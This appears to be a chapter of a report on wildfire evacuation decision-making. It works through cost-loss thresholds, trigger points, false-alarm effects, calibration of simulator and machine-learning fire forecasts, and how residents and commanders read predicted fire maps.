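### How long the decision can wait

Suppose that at noon a simulator shows a fire reaching a town at 16:00, and that officials need two hours to decide, notify residents and get them out. If the forecast is right, they must start by 14:00. If the fire is moving 35 per cent faster than forecast, it will cover the remaining distance in 4/1.35 hours, or 2 hours 58 minutes, and arrive at 14:58. Officials would then have to start by about 12:58. A controller who waited until 14:00 to look at the map again would have only 58 minutes before the fire arrived.

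In the underpredictions that Cruz and Alexander collected, fires moved on average twice as fast as forecast. If this fire did the same, it would reach the town at 14:00, and the latest time to start would be noon.

Cova, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Simulating Dire Wildfire Scenarios*, call a situation "dire" when an evacuation needs more time than the fire allows. They divide the time needed by the time available and subtract one, so any score above zero is dire. In their worked example, a deputy reports a fire two miles from a community at 13:00, moving at one mile an hour. Residents need an hour and a half to leave and have two hours, so the score is −0.25, and officials warn them straight away. At 13:30 a gusting wind triples the fire's speed. The fire is now half an hour away, residents still need an hour, and the score rises to 1. At 14:00 the fire enters the community with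 some people still there. The officials made no obvious mistake, but their half-hour margin was too small for a forecast that assumed a steady wind.

Paradise, California, had 13 near misses in the two decades before the 2018 Camp Fire. Cova and colleagues report that officials planned for an evacuation of two to three hours, but homes on the town's northern edge would catch fire in less than 90 minutes. Officials were used to near misses and waited to judge the fire's direction and speed before ordering the first warnings.

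Estimates of the time needed to evacuate can also be wrong. Bassler's *When are wildfire evacuations most dangerous?* describes a doctoral study by Arthur Rohaert at Lund University, which found that people fleeing fires drive more slowly and leave larger gaps between cars than usual. Estimates that ignore this are probably too short.

### Trigger points

Commanders can decide in advance to act when the fire reaches a chosen place. Li (2015) notes that they usually pick a prominent feature, such as a ridgeline, and recommend evacuation when the fire crosses it. Researchers have since used fire simulators to calculate such lines, working backwards from the town to find all the points from which the fire would take as long to reach the town as residents need to leave.

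If a fire moves faster than forecast, a trigger point gives residents more time to leave than a fixed evacuation time does. Suppose the fire in the earlier example is 12 kilometres from the town at noon and is forecast to travel at three kilometres an hour. Residents need two hours, so the trigger is a ridge six kilometres out. If the fire moves 35 per cent faster, it crosses the ridge at 13:29 and reaches the town 89 minutes later. Residents still have too little time, but they have half an hour more than a decision at 14:00 would have left them.

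To get the full two hours, officials have to place the trigger for the faster fire, 8.1 kilometres out. If the forecast is right, the fire crosses that line at 13:18 and people leave 42 minutes earlier than necessary. That precaution is worthwhile at any cost-loss ratio discussed here.

Kalogeropoulos, in *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries*, replaces the single line with a band, because the fire's speed and the evacuation time are both uncertain. The method compares the two with a reliability index:

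β = (A − N) / √(s_A² + s_N²)

A and N are the average estimates of the time available and the time needed, and s_A and s_N are their standard deviations. If both times follow a normal distribution, β gives the chance that people will have enough time. Kalogeropoulos applied the method to the fire at Mati, in Greece, which killed 104 people on 23 July 2018. The time needed came from four evacuation simulations, which ranged from 57 to 89 minutes and were summarised as an average of 75 with a standard deviation of 6.

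Suppose a fire is expected to reach such a town in 120 minutes, with a standard deviation of 40. Then β is about 1.1, and the chance of running out of time is 13 per cent. The standard deviation of 6 minutes for the evacuation time looks too small for four results spread over 32 minutes, but doubling it raises the chance only to 14 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the fire. If the fire's standard deviation stays at a third of its expected travel time, cutting the chance to 2 per cent would mean ordering the 75-minute evacuation when the fire is still about four hours away. Many fires that far away never reach the town, so earlier orders lead to more false alarms.

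At Mati, the trigger-line method could not have identified a safe time to evacuate. The fire advanced at an average of 35 metres a minute, with bursts of 110, and started so close to the town that it was already too late to evacuate when someone first detected the fire. Towns need a second plan for fires that start inside the trigger line, and that plan cannot depend on waiting for a forecast map.

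A trigger is only useful if people can tell when the fire has crossed it. Li, Cova and Dennison start from a calculated boundary around Julian, California, search for named features near it, pick the ones most visible from the surroundings and work out how much warning each would give. In separate work, Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) simulate the traffic as well as the fire, so decision makers no longer have to guess the evacuation time. Either method still requires deciding beforehand what counts as crossing. If the trigger is a ridge, a spot fire on the town's side should count, even if the main front is still behind the ridge.

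### Whether to wait for a better forecast

Before the last moment, a controller can wait for another forecast. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to this choice, with the example of an organiser who can cancel an outdoor event cheaply on Thursday or more expensively on Friday. Waiting has two possible costs. The next forecast may look bad, and the organiser then pays the higher price. Or it may look good and be wrong, and the organiser suffers the whole loss. Acting now is better when

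C_now < p′ × C_later + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L

where p′ is the chance that the next forecast will call for action, and p̂ is the chance of harm if it does not.

Suppose a town has an 8 per cent chance of burning, and a new model run in an hour will change that to either 36 per cent (with probability 0.2) or 1 per cent (with probability 0.8). With L at 50 and C_later as the cost of evacuating in an hour, waiting costs an average of 0.2 × C_later + 0.8 × 0.01 × 50, or 0.2 × C_later + 0.4. If evacuating costs 1 either now or in an hour, waiting costs 0.6 and is the better choice, although 8 per cent is well above the threshold. If the delay raises the cost of evacuating to 5, because the road will be smoky and crowded, waiting costs 1.4 and the controller should act now. The two choices are equal when evacuating in an hour costs three times as much as evacuating now.

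The calculation assumes that people use the second forecast properly, and they may not. *Decisions with weather warnings when waiting is an option* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could act on an unreliable early warning or wait for a better one while protection became more expensive. Participants sensibly waited less when the early warning was more reliable, but its reliability also affected what they chose after waiting and receiving the better warning. The early warning seems to have kept some of its influence after it was out of date, as the first numbers do in anchoring experiments.

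### When leaving becomes the danger

The basic rule treats the downside of acting as fixed, but an evacuation that starts late puts people on the road as the fire arrives. Bushfire CRC's *100 years of 'stay or go'* (2009) describes a study of 552 civilian deaths in Australia over a century, in which the largest group died while fleeing late. Nogrady (2016) reports a later analysis of Australian deaths between 1901 and 2011, in which late evacuation was the main activity of 48 per cent of the victims considered, and about 60 per cent of those who died outdoors were within 100 metres of home.

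People also die when they stay, especially on the worst days. According to CSIRO's *Life loss database*, more than 75 per cent of the deaths in weather now rated Catastrophic happened inside buildings, mostly homes where people were trying to shelter. Bassler reports that 35 of the 173 deaths on Black Saturday occurred during evacuation. The pattern was different between 2010 and 2020. Risk Frontiers, an Australian company that studies natural disasters, counted about 65 deaths in Australian bushfires in that period, including 24 firefighters and 11 people who were evacuating late or had not tried to leave.

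None of these figures gives the risk of leaving late, because nobody counted the people who left late and survived. They do show that leaving late and sheltering unprepared are both dangerous, so it is best to decide whether to leave or shelter before either becomes necessary.

The rule can include this danger. Let s be the chance that a fire which reaches the town catches residents on the road, and R the loss if it does. Evacuating now costs C + psR on average and not evacuating costs pL, so evacuation is better when

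p > C / (L − sR)

I set R at 80, assuming that a car is a worse place than a house. If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2 per cent when nobody will be caught, 3.3 per cent when s is a quarter and 10 per cent when s is a half. Once s passes 0.625, the denominator is negative, and ordering an evacuation is the wrong choice however certain the fire is.

At that point officials should still warn the town, but with different advice. Sending people to a nearby sports oval or solid building puts few of them on the road, so officials don't need to be very sure of the forecast before doing it. Police and crews did this at Dunalley when they directed residents to the hotel. Once it is too late to evacuate, a controller has to change the message quickly, and must have chosen the shelter beforehand.

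### Whether false alarms wear people out

With a threshold of 2 per cent, most warnings will be false alarms. If people stop responding as a result, the low threshold loses some of its benefit.

Roulston and Smith put this into the model by adding the share of people who comply. If a fixed share ignore every warning, the threshold stays the same, because those people neither pay the cost of acting nor avoid the loss. The threshold changes if compliance falls as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the threshold, so if a town were warned at 2 per cent, 2 per cent of its people would respond. The best threshold is then about 58 per cent, even when acting costs almost nothing. They point out that the British weather service used 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather.

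This is the best argument against warning early and often, but it depends on an assumed relation between false alarms and compliance that Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. It also depends on forecasts of 90 per cent being as common as forecasts of 10 per cent. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rare, as they are for extreme events, and assumed that the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5 per cent.

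Tornadoes have provided most of the evidence about real warnings, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reviews studies of whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and the length of the warning. Ripberger and others found that people who perceived more false alarms trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond. In a survey of 804 people, Trainor and others (2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not what they thought the ratio was. Other studies in the review found no effect.

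Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the number of warnings in a person's county nor the actual share that were false alarms predicted whether the person took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The surveys were a weak test because few respondents lived in counties with reliable warnings to compare. In the average respondent's county, 87 or 88 per cent of warnings were false alarms, and for about 30 per cent of respondents, all of them were. The surveys also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

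Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave people in Britain nine seasons of forecasts and then measured how much they would pay for protection in a tenth. False alarms made up about 28 per cent of warnings in one group and 57 per cent in another. People who had seen more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability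 stated in the forecast.

Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that, among people in bushfire-prone parts of Victoria, fatigue reduced attention to bushfire warnings but was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. If needless official warnings had been the main cause, fatigue should have grown as they accumulated. The same researcher's thesis, *Warning fatigue*, suggests that media stories during the winter had tired people of the subject before the first official warning. A related paper, *'Deaf Ears'*, warns that managers worried about tiring the public may delay a warning or play down the threat.

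Together, these studies suggest that false alarms weaken responses, but modestly. Under the cost-loss rule, if one needless warning reduces the benefit of warning people before the next real fire by 1 per cent, and that benefit is worth 50, the needless warning costs an extra 0.5. This raises the threshold from 2 to about 3 per cent. A 10 per cent reduction would raise it to about 11 per cent. None of these studies measured the reduction for a bushfire town, but even a 10 per cent reduction would not have justified leaving a town such as Dunalley out of the early warnings.

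### Crews cannot be in two towns

Sending fire engines to one town, unlike issuing a warning, leaves another with less protection, and that loss counts against moving them.

Suppose two towns would each lose 50 units if they burned, and crews would save a fifth of the loss in the town they defended. If the first town has a 30 per cent chance of burning and the second 10 per cent, crews would save an average of 0.3 × 0.2 × 50, or 3 units, in the first and 1 unit in the second. When the potential loss and the share crews can save are the same in both towns, the threshold for sending crews to the first is the second town's probability of burning. That could be 10 per cent or 60, and it doesn't depend on the 2 per cent threshold that justifies a warning.

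A controller can therefore be right to warn a town but send it no crews. Worst-case maps are a sound basis for warnings, but they are a poor basis for deciding where to send crews because comparing two worst cases does not show which town is in more danger. A controller who overrides the forecast to protect one town with another town's engines is also acting as if the second town is in less danger than forecast, and so needs to look at the evidence for both.

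### When the percentage is not a probability

The cost-loss rule assumes calibrated probabilities, as Jewson and colleagues state, but fire simulators do not necessarily supply them. Louis and Matthews made "probability burnt" maps by running Phoenix with five successive weather forecasts and calculating the share of runs in which each place burned. They had no objective way to weight the runs, so they left them unweighted. Such a map can show only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent.

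Five runs are far too few to tell whether a town's chance of burning is below a threshold of 2 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent and the runs are independent, all five will show the town unburned about one time in six. An analyst would need about 150 independent runs, none showing the town burning, to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 2 per cent.

More runs do not help if they all share the same mistake. At Warrimoo, all five weather forecasts put the sea breeze on the wrong side of the fire. The runs still differed enough to produce a plausible-looking probability map, and Louis and Matthews use the case to warn against relying on this method when the weather model has missed the broad pattern. An ensemble measures only the uncertainty its designers included. A controller should read "0 per cent" on such a map as "none of these runs burned this spot" and check what was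 varied between runs.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a machine-learning system that estimates the danger of a fire starting the next day around the Mediterranean. They improved its calibration and had it report how uncertain each forecast was. But their records contain only about one fire for every two million ordinary cases, so they trained and tested the system on a selection with one fire for every two ordinary cases. A probability calibrated on that selection would be much too high for an ordinary day, so an agency would have to recalibrate it against the frequency of real fires before comparing it with a threshold.

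Until an agency has checked its simulator's percentages against what burned, it can use them to rank places by danger but should not put much trust in the difference between 1 and 3 per cent. Such errors matter less for a town at 30 per cent, because even if the true figure were a third of that, it would be five times the 2 per cent threshold.

### Conditions for overriding in each direction

A controller is justified in warning a town that the forecast shows as safe if a report or reading that the simulator run did not include raises the probability of danger to about 2 per cent or more, and residents still have time to follow the warning's advice. If the forecast probability is 1 per cent, that evidence must be about twice as likely to appear when the town is in danger as when it is not. If the forecast is a single outline without probabilities, a town just outside it is probably above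 2 per cent already, because errors in predicted speed and direction are usually large.

Withholding a warning from a town that the forecast shows in danger requires much more:

- The evidence is something that a person or an instrument has observed, and the simulator run did not include it.
- It favours safety by a wide margin, about 21 to 1 for a 30 per cent forecast.
- It will still be true after any wind change that the forecast contains.
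- Enough time remains to warn the town later if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

Few reports from a fire satisfy all of these. A report that one flank is quiet would not be enough if the wind is due to change. It might be enough if a crew finds that the fire is in a different valley from the one entered in the simulator and that the wind is carrying it away from the town. Even then, an analyst should rerun the simulator from the correct location, which takes minutes.

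The fourth condition becomes impossible to meet as time passes. In the earlier example, a controller who withholds the warning at 12:15 can still reconsider, but by 14:00 the decision is final. Doubts that justify waiting at noon therefore do not justify it two hours later, even if the evidence is the same.

Cancelling a warning, or shrinking the area it covers, is also an override towards reassurance if the forecast still shows danger there, and it needs equally strong evidence. Officers can often take a smaller step, such as lowering the message from "leave now" to "be ready to leave" if the evidence favours safety by only 5 to 1. This does little harm and keeps people listening.

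### When the fire is outside the model's range

Some fires spread in ways the simulator cannot calculate, such as by mass spotting or from house to house. Louis and Matthews left fires in extreme weather out of their tests, partly because they were unsure that Phoenix's equations apply in such conditions. Phoenix's percentages are unreliable in these cases, so the controller cannot simply update them with a likelihood ratio.

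The controller can still estimate how likely it is that the model has failed, and how much danger the town would be in if it had. Suppose the forecast gives a town a 1 per cent chance of burning, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model no longer applies, in which case the town's chance of burning is 25 per cent. The combined probability is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 1, or 5.8 per cent, nearly three times the 2 per cent threshold. A warning would be justified even if the chance that the model had failed were only a little over 4 per cent.

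Doubt about a model can justify a warning when the model forecasts safety, but it does far less to justify withholding one when the model forecasts danger. Suppose the forecast gives a town a 30 per cent chance of being reached by the fire, and an officer thinks the true figure would be 1 per cent if the model were wrong. To bring the combined probability below 2 per cent, the officer would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the model was wrong. The officers in Tasmania had reasons to doubt a simulator they had never used before, but they were nowhere near that sure.

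Kondylatos and colleagues suggest rejecting a forecast when its uncertainty passes a set limit. That is useful for planning the next day's patrols, when someone can look at the rejected cases again. During a fire, rejecting the forecast leaves the controller with the same decision and less information. In practice, the controller should do four things:

- Treat the mapped edge as the least the fire is likely to do, if the missing process speeds fires up, as most of them do.
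- Recalculate the last moment to act with at least double the forecast speed.
- Use trigger points and reports of where the fire is now, rather than predicted arrival times.
- Keep some crews uncommitted, because nobody can rank the towns reliably.

Where crews have held a section of the fire's edge, the controller may relax a warning for the area behind that section only if the evidence meets the four conditions for withholding a warning.

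## How a forecast's uncertainty is shown to commanders and the public

A controller needs a probability to compare a town's danger with an action threshold, but fire analysts rarely give one. The Victorian analysts whom Begg and colleagues interviewed had no standard words for likelihood or standard way to state their confidence. They often described what a fire had the "potential" to do, a word that leaves a controller unable to tell whether the chance is 2 per cent or 60.

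### Five forms of forecast

| Form | What it conveys | What it hides | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted perimeter | Where the fire will be at one time, if the inputs are right | How far out the line may be, and on which side | Two to five minutes when automatic |
| Arrival-time lines | When the fire should reach each place | How much the error in arrival time grows with distance | No extra time; the same run produces them |
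| Most-likely and worst-case maps | How much worse than expected the fire could be | How likely the worst case is | One more run per map, plus the analyst's time to choose the weather |
| Ensemble probability map | The share of runs in which each place burned | Any mistake the runs have in common | 40 to 100 minutes for 20 runs made one after another at the automatic rate; much less if they run together |
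| Spoken briefing | The analyst's reasons and doubts | Whatever the listener forgets or mishears | A few minutes, once the analyst has a forecast |

A map showing a single predicted perimeter is the quickest to make, but it is also the easiest to misuse. One planning officer told Begg and colleagues that whatever caveats an agency adds, "people will just focus in on a line". An incident controller suggested drawing a fuzzy edge instead. Officers also wanted each map to include a time stamp and the assumptions behind it, such as how sure the analyst was of the ignition point.

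Two officers called arrival-time lines vital, but the lines look more precise than they are. If a fire could spread 35 per cent faster or slower than forecast, one shown three hours from a town could take anywhere from 2 hours 13 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes to arrive. That range is more than twice the gap between lines drawn an hour apart.

Worst-case maps depend on how severe the analyst makes the simulated weather. One controller asks for "the absolute worst thing that can happen here today", but no rule sets how severe that weather should be, so one analyst's worst case could be a one-in-five outcome and another's one in a hundred. Other officers prefer "what if" maps, which show where the fire would go if it escaped at a particular point. These maps also give no probability, but they help a commander choose which part of the line to hold.

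Ensemble maps give the percentage chance that an area will burn, but that figure can hide the most useful information. On the five-run map that Louis and Matthews made of the Coolac grass fire, a broad area to the north-east had a 60 per cent chance of burning. In the three latest weather forecasts, a wind change reached the fire by 5 pm and turned its northern flank into a new front, but in the two earlier forecasts it did not. A commander who saw only "60 per cent" would not know that the outcome depended on the wind change, which weather stations to the west might detect before it reached the fire, or that the three latest forecasts agreed about it.

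Officers in the survey by Neale and colleagues liked spoken briefings best. In conversation, an analyst can explain that the fire's direction is fairly certain until the wind changes but the ignition point is a guess, and the commander can ask what would happen if the guess were wrong. However, a conversation leaves no record unless somebody writes it down.

A stated confidence helps only if the forecaster and the reader understand the words the same way. An agency could decide, for example, that "likely" means a chance of at least 60 per cent. Begg and colleagues' interviewees suggested using percentages, or a confidence bar like the one in Bureau of Meteorology forecasts.

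### Twenty runs and three lines

For the State Mine fire, Fox-Hughes and colleagues ran Phoenix and Spark with 20 different wind directions each. On each map they drew lines around the land that burned in at least 1, 10 and 19 of the runs. The simulated fires fanned out widely.

A simplified example shows how to read such a map. In every run, the fire travels ten kilometres and burns everything within 20 degrees of the wind's direction. The analyst makes 20 runs, shifting the wind in two-degree steps from 19 degrees left of the forecast direction to 19 degrees right of it.

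| Land that burned in | Angle from the forecast direction | Width ten kilometres out |
|---|---|---|
| At least 19 runs | Up to 3° either side | About 1 km |
| At least 10 runs | Up to 21° either side | About 7 km |
| At least 1 run | Up to 39° either side | About 14 km |

A single run with the forecast wind would show a fire seven kilometres wide at that distance, almost the same as the middle line. A town ten kilometres out and 30 degrees to the right would be 1.7 kilometres outside that perimeter. But the town burns in five of the 20 ensemble runs, those with the wind at least 11 degrees to the right, so the ensemble map would show a 25 per cent chance of burning there.

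The town's real chance of burning could be quite different, because equal steps give a 19-degree error the same weight as a one-degree error, although small errors are normally more common. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the wind will carry this fire to the town 16 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, it will do so 30 per cent of the time.

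The 20 runs also vary only the wind direction. If there is an even chance that the fire will stop or slow down within ten kilometres, the town's 25 per cent falls to about 12. Every simulator made the State Mine fire spread too fast, and changing the wind direction would not have corrected that. Fox-Hughes and colleagues varied only one input at a time, so none of their runs combined a wind that was too strong with fuel that was too heavy. They suggest using an ensemble of weather forecasts instead, in which wind, temperature and humidity change together as they do in real weather.

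For most of the simulators, the area that burned in at least 19 runs contained most of the real fire. This does not show that a map calling that area 95 per cent likely to burn is well calibrated, because calibration depends on how much of the land inside the mapped area burned. A map that is far too large can contain the whole fire and still be badly calibrated. At Kurri Kurri, north of Sydney, Louis and Matthews found that at least four of five runs covered nearly all the land that burned. But the runs also carried the northern flank much farther than the real fire went, probably because crews and aircraft were fighting it there.

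Checking whether a forecast percentage is accurate requires many fires. If an agency collected records of 40 fires, each with one town given a 25 per cent chance of burning, and that figure was right, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that between 5 and 15 of the towns burned. Six burnt towns would be consistent with the forecast, but six is also the average result if the true chance is 15 per cent. Neighbouring cells on one map can't replace additional fires, because the same wind error affects all of them.

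The outermost of the three lines matters most for warnings because even one run in 20 is 5 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold used earlier. Land outside that line may also have a chance of burning above the threshold, since 20 runs are too few to rule that out.

### Uncertainty estimates in learned models

Machine-learned models can produce percentages much faster, and researchers have begun to add estimates of how far to trust them. The usual method is to train several neural networks on the same records, or to sample several versions of one network, and compare their answers. If N versions give the probabilities p₁ to p_N, and their average is p, the disagreement among them is

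σ² = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p)²

If four networks each give a place a 50 per cent chance of burning, the average is 0.5 and the variance between their predictions, σ², is zero. The predictions match but the outcome is still uncertain, which researchers call data uncertainty. If two networks give 10 per cent and two give 90, the average is still 0.5, but σ² is 0.16. This disagreement is called model uncertainty, and it arises because the networks have not learned enough to give consistent predictions.

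Kondylatos and colleagues estimated both data uncertainty and model uncertainty in their system for forecasting where fires will start in the Mediterranean. They trained it on the years 2006 to 2019 and tested it on 2021 and 2022. Estimating uncertainty reduced the calibration error by only 2.1 per cent. When they extended the forecasts from one day to ten, data uncertainty grew but model uncertainty, which reflects how much the networks disagree, stayed about the same. Someone who saw only model uncertainty therefore could not tell that the tenth day's forecast was less certain than the first day's.

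*Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (Chakravarty, 2025) measured uncertainty in fire spread only as disagreement between different versions of a prediction. It used records of 607 fires in the western United States from 2018 to 2021. The paper compared three ways of producing the versions, and in all three the uncertainty was concentrated near the predicted edge of the fire. It proposes "buffer zones" of 20 to 60 metres around that edge for emergency planning.

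A 60-metre buffer is far too narrow to rely on. The model's input data had cells 375 metres wide, so that is less than a sixth of one cell's width. A fire moving at three kilometres an hour would cross the buffer in just over a minute.

The percentages themselves were also poor. Chakravarty reports an expected calibration error of 0.51 to 0.54, meaning that the stated probabilities differed from how often the places given them burned by more than 50 percentage points on average. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for burnt and 0 for unburnt, so lower is better. The three methods scored between 0.265 and 0.294, worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every cell a 50 per cent chance. The likely cause is that Chakravarty used a weighted training method to stop the network from ignoring rare events such as burning cells,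 which tends to inflate the probabilities. Recalibrating against real frequencies might fix much of this, but until then commanders should ignore the percentages.

Networks trained on the same fires can agree with each other and all be wrong. A model trained on American fires has no examples of a eucalypt forest throwing embers 30 kilometres ahead. Several versions of it might all give a distant town almost no chance of burning, so their disagreement would be close to zero where the forecast was worst. Conditions can also move outside the training data within one continent. Kondylatos and colleagues show that temperature and humidity on fire days differ between countries, months and years. A useful safeguard would be to compare the day's wind, dryness and vegetation with the range in the training records and flag any value outside it, whether or not the networks agree.

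### Whether a stated probability improves decisions

A well-calibrated percentage helps only if people can act on it. Psychologists have tested this with weather forecasts. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had 304 students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads ice-free. On each of 120 simulated days, they read a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000. If they did not salt and the temperature reached freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Students who finished with enough money in their budgets received a small cash prize.

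By the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent. They could not tell from a forecast low of 35°F whether it was.

LeClerc gave each student one of four kinds of forecast:

- the temperature alone
- the temperature and a probability, such as a 20 per cent chance of freezing
- the temperature and a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this
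- the temperature and advice on whether to salt, from a computer that had weighed the uncertainty and the costs

Across the dissertation's experiments, non-experts made better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty, although the best wording varied with the situation. In the road-salting experiments, advice alone did not improve decisions, and participants who received both advice and a probability did best.

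*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) summarises this line of research, including LeClerc's work, which Joslyn supervised. Numbers such as "30% chance" helped people tell when precautions were needed and made them trust the forecast more. People without higher education benefited too.

The experiments resemble fire warnings only loosely. The students made 120 decisions and learned the result of each, whereas a resident may face one such decision in a lifetime. The chance of freezing was never below 10 per cent. In half of the trials LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, which raised every chance to at least 26 per cent, so the best policy in those trials was to salt every night. A bushfire warning may be justified at 2 per cent, and showing people the probability seems to help least when it is low. LeClerc notes that in an earlier experiment people gained nothing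 from seeing the probability when it was low but still high enough to justify salting.

### Misreadings of the hurricane cone

Hurricane forecasters have been trying to show the public uncertainty for longer than fire agencies have. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the US National Hurricane Center used to publish its forecast track as a line, and experts kept urging people not to "focus on the skinny line". In 2002 it introduced the "cone of uncertainty", which widens with time to show where the storm's centre will probably go. Wind, rain and flooding can extend well outside the cone.

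Hurricane forecast maps replaced a misleading line with a cone, but the cone's edge is also misleading. In experiments described by Rice Farming, an American trade magazine, students at Colorado State University decided whether to evacuate a town on a map. Those who saw the cone mostly evacuated towns inside it and mostly stayed in towns outside it, with a sharp change at the edge. Others saw moving symbols that followed many possible tracks, and their willingness to evacuate declined gradually with distance, as the danger does. The students had little experience of hurricanes, so coastal residents might respond differently.

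Redesigning the cone has had smaller effects. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a survey in Florida and Georgia that compared the traditional graphic with a newer one that also marks inland areas under a storm watch. People who saw the new version identified those areas more accurately, but they did not think the storm was more dangerous or plan to do more about it. *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* reports tests of graphics that show uncertainty about a storm's strength. In a survey of Florida residents, the first versions performed much like the cone. The researchers revised them based on people's comments, and the new versions improved understanding of some aspects of the forecast.

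A predicted fire perimeter has a hard edge, like the cone. Residents just outside it may feel safe, even though in the ensemble example a town 1.7 kilometres outside the perimeter has a 25 per cent chance of the fire reaching it.

### Publishing predicted fire maps

Until recently, Australian fire agencies made prediction maps for their own staff, with a few exceptions. Neale and colleagues mention a map from the 2015 Pinery fire in South Australia that was drawn for the incident team but released publicly. According to Natural Hazards Research Australia (2024), the 2019–20 season was the first in which the rural fire services of New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory regularly shared such maps with the public. In Victoria, the Country Fire Authority sometimes published maps of "potential impact zones", for instance in East Gippsland that summer. Later inquiries recommended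 using predictions more in public messages.

Neale and colleagues found that officers with more than 20 years' service were more willing to publish a forecast map than those with less, though they had expected the opposite. They described a fire near a town, with bad fire weather due the next day and an analyst's map showing that the town might be hit. Officers rated how likely they were to take each of four actions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with more than 20 years' service averaged 3.68 and the others 3.25, a clear difference. Officers in senior posts averaged 3.64 and junior ones 3.43, but that gap could be chance.

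The score is a rough measure of willingness to publish. Only two of the four actions showed the map to the public. One was presenting it at a town meeting, and the other was posting it on social media and sending it to the news media. The remaining two were preparing a warning and sending the map to firefighters. Officers' answers to the four questions were only loosely related, so a veteran could score highly by favouring warnings and meetings while disliking social media.

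Most of the Victorian officers whom Begg and colleagues interviewed supported publishing forecast maps. Several thought agencies had a moral duty to share what they knew, and one controller would rather frighten people unnecessarily than leave them unprepared. The officers' main worry was that residents would take a map of an extreme scenario as a guarantee that places outside the line were safe. Another was that people who could get a map on their phones would stop coming to community meetings, where an officer could talk to them about their own street. Some also feared legal trouble, but the researchers considered this fear poorly founded because Australian law does not prevent agencies from releasing reasonably accurate hazard information.

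### How residents read the maps

Natural Hazards Research Australia has since funded a research programme on public prediction maps, which began with interviews with 94 residents of three recently burned areas. ARR.News' *Community insight helps protect against bushfire injury and loss of life* (2024) quotes Erica Kuligowski, one of the programme's researchers, on the value of explaining a bushfire map in person. Without an explanation, residents may fill the gaps from their own experience and reach wrong conclusions.

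The largest test is a survey by Dootson, McKay and colleagues (2025), reported in *Predictions in public*. It randomly assigned 3,507 Australians to one of 44 maps of a simulated fire in Western Australia. Each map appeared as a Facebook post, with a star marking the reader's location. Forty were prediction maps with outlines for 6, 12 and 24 hours, and four were ordinary warning maps. The prediction maps varied in colour, fill pattern, border and whether they marked an evacuation route.

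The map's design made little difference. People trusted maps in the colours of the national warning system slightly more than red or grey ones, and those who saw an evacuation route were very slightly more likely to say they would go to an evacuation centre. No combination was clearly best. The star's position had a larger effect, but it was still small. The survey did not test whether stating a probability would help.

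Of the 3,190 people who saw a prediction map, 75 per cent thought it showed where the fire would go, and 54 per cent thought it showed the worst case. Respondents could choose both answers. More than half also thought it showed where people must evacuate from, which it did not.

People also believed the longer forecasts more. Those with experience of bushfires rated the likelihood that the fire would spread as shown at about 60 out of 100 for the 6-hour outline, 64 for 12 hours and 70 for 24. Those without experience gave slightly lower figures, which also rose with the length of the forecast. Dootson and colleagues suggest that some respondents did not understand how much a fire can change in a day. They may instead have been judging whether the fire would have reached the outline by then, which does become more likely with time.

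Dootson, McKay and colleagues (2026) held six focus groups in Queensland, Western Australia and South Australia with 34 people, all of whom had some direct or second-hand experience of bushfires. Participants regarded the predicted fire outlines for earlier times as more certain, because the weather would have less time to change. They attributed the uncertainty mostly to the wind, and few mentioned embers, fuel or terrain.

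People in the groups also made errors that a questionnaire might not have revealed. They noticed red first and took it for the fire's current position, which shaped how they understood everything else. They thought jagged outlines were more accurate than smooth ones, although the jaggedness may come only from the fuel map. Some treated the prediction as a kind of official warning area.

Confusing the predicted fire area with the warning area could be dangerous when the two differ. At Roleystone, in Western Australia, the participants' marker was inside the predicted fire area but outside every warning area. At Esk, in Queensland, it was inside a warning area but outside the prediction. People in the latest outline, or just outside the prediction, tended to say they would prepare or wait for an updated map, a call from the emergency services or signs of the fire itself. By the time they see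 those signs, it may be too late to leave safely.

### One instruction, or the uncertainty as well

An agency could avoid these misreadings by publishing only an instruction, such as "leave now". This makes most sense in the last hour, when people have no time to interpret a map. It also makes sense when the probability is low, because a family that reads "2 per cent" may stay when leaving is the better choice. Commanders may also want less detail. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

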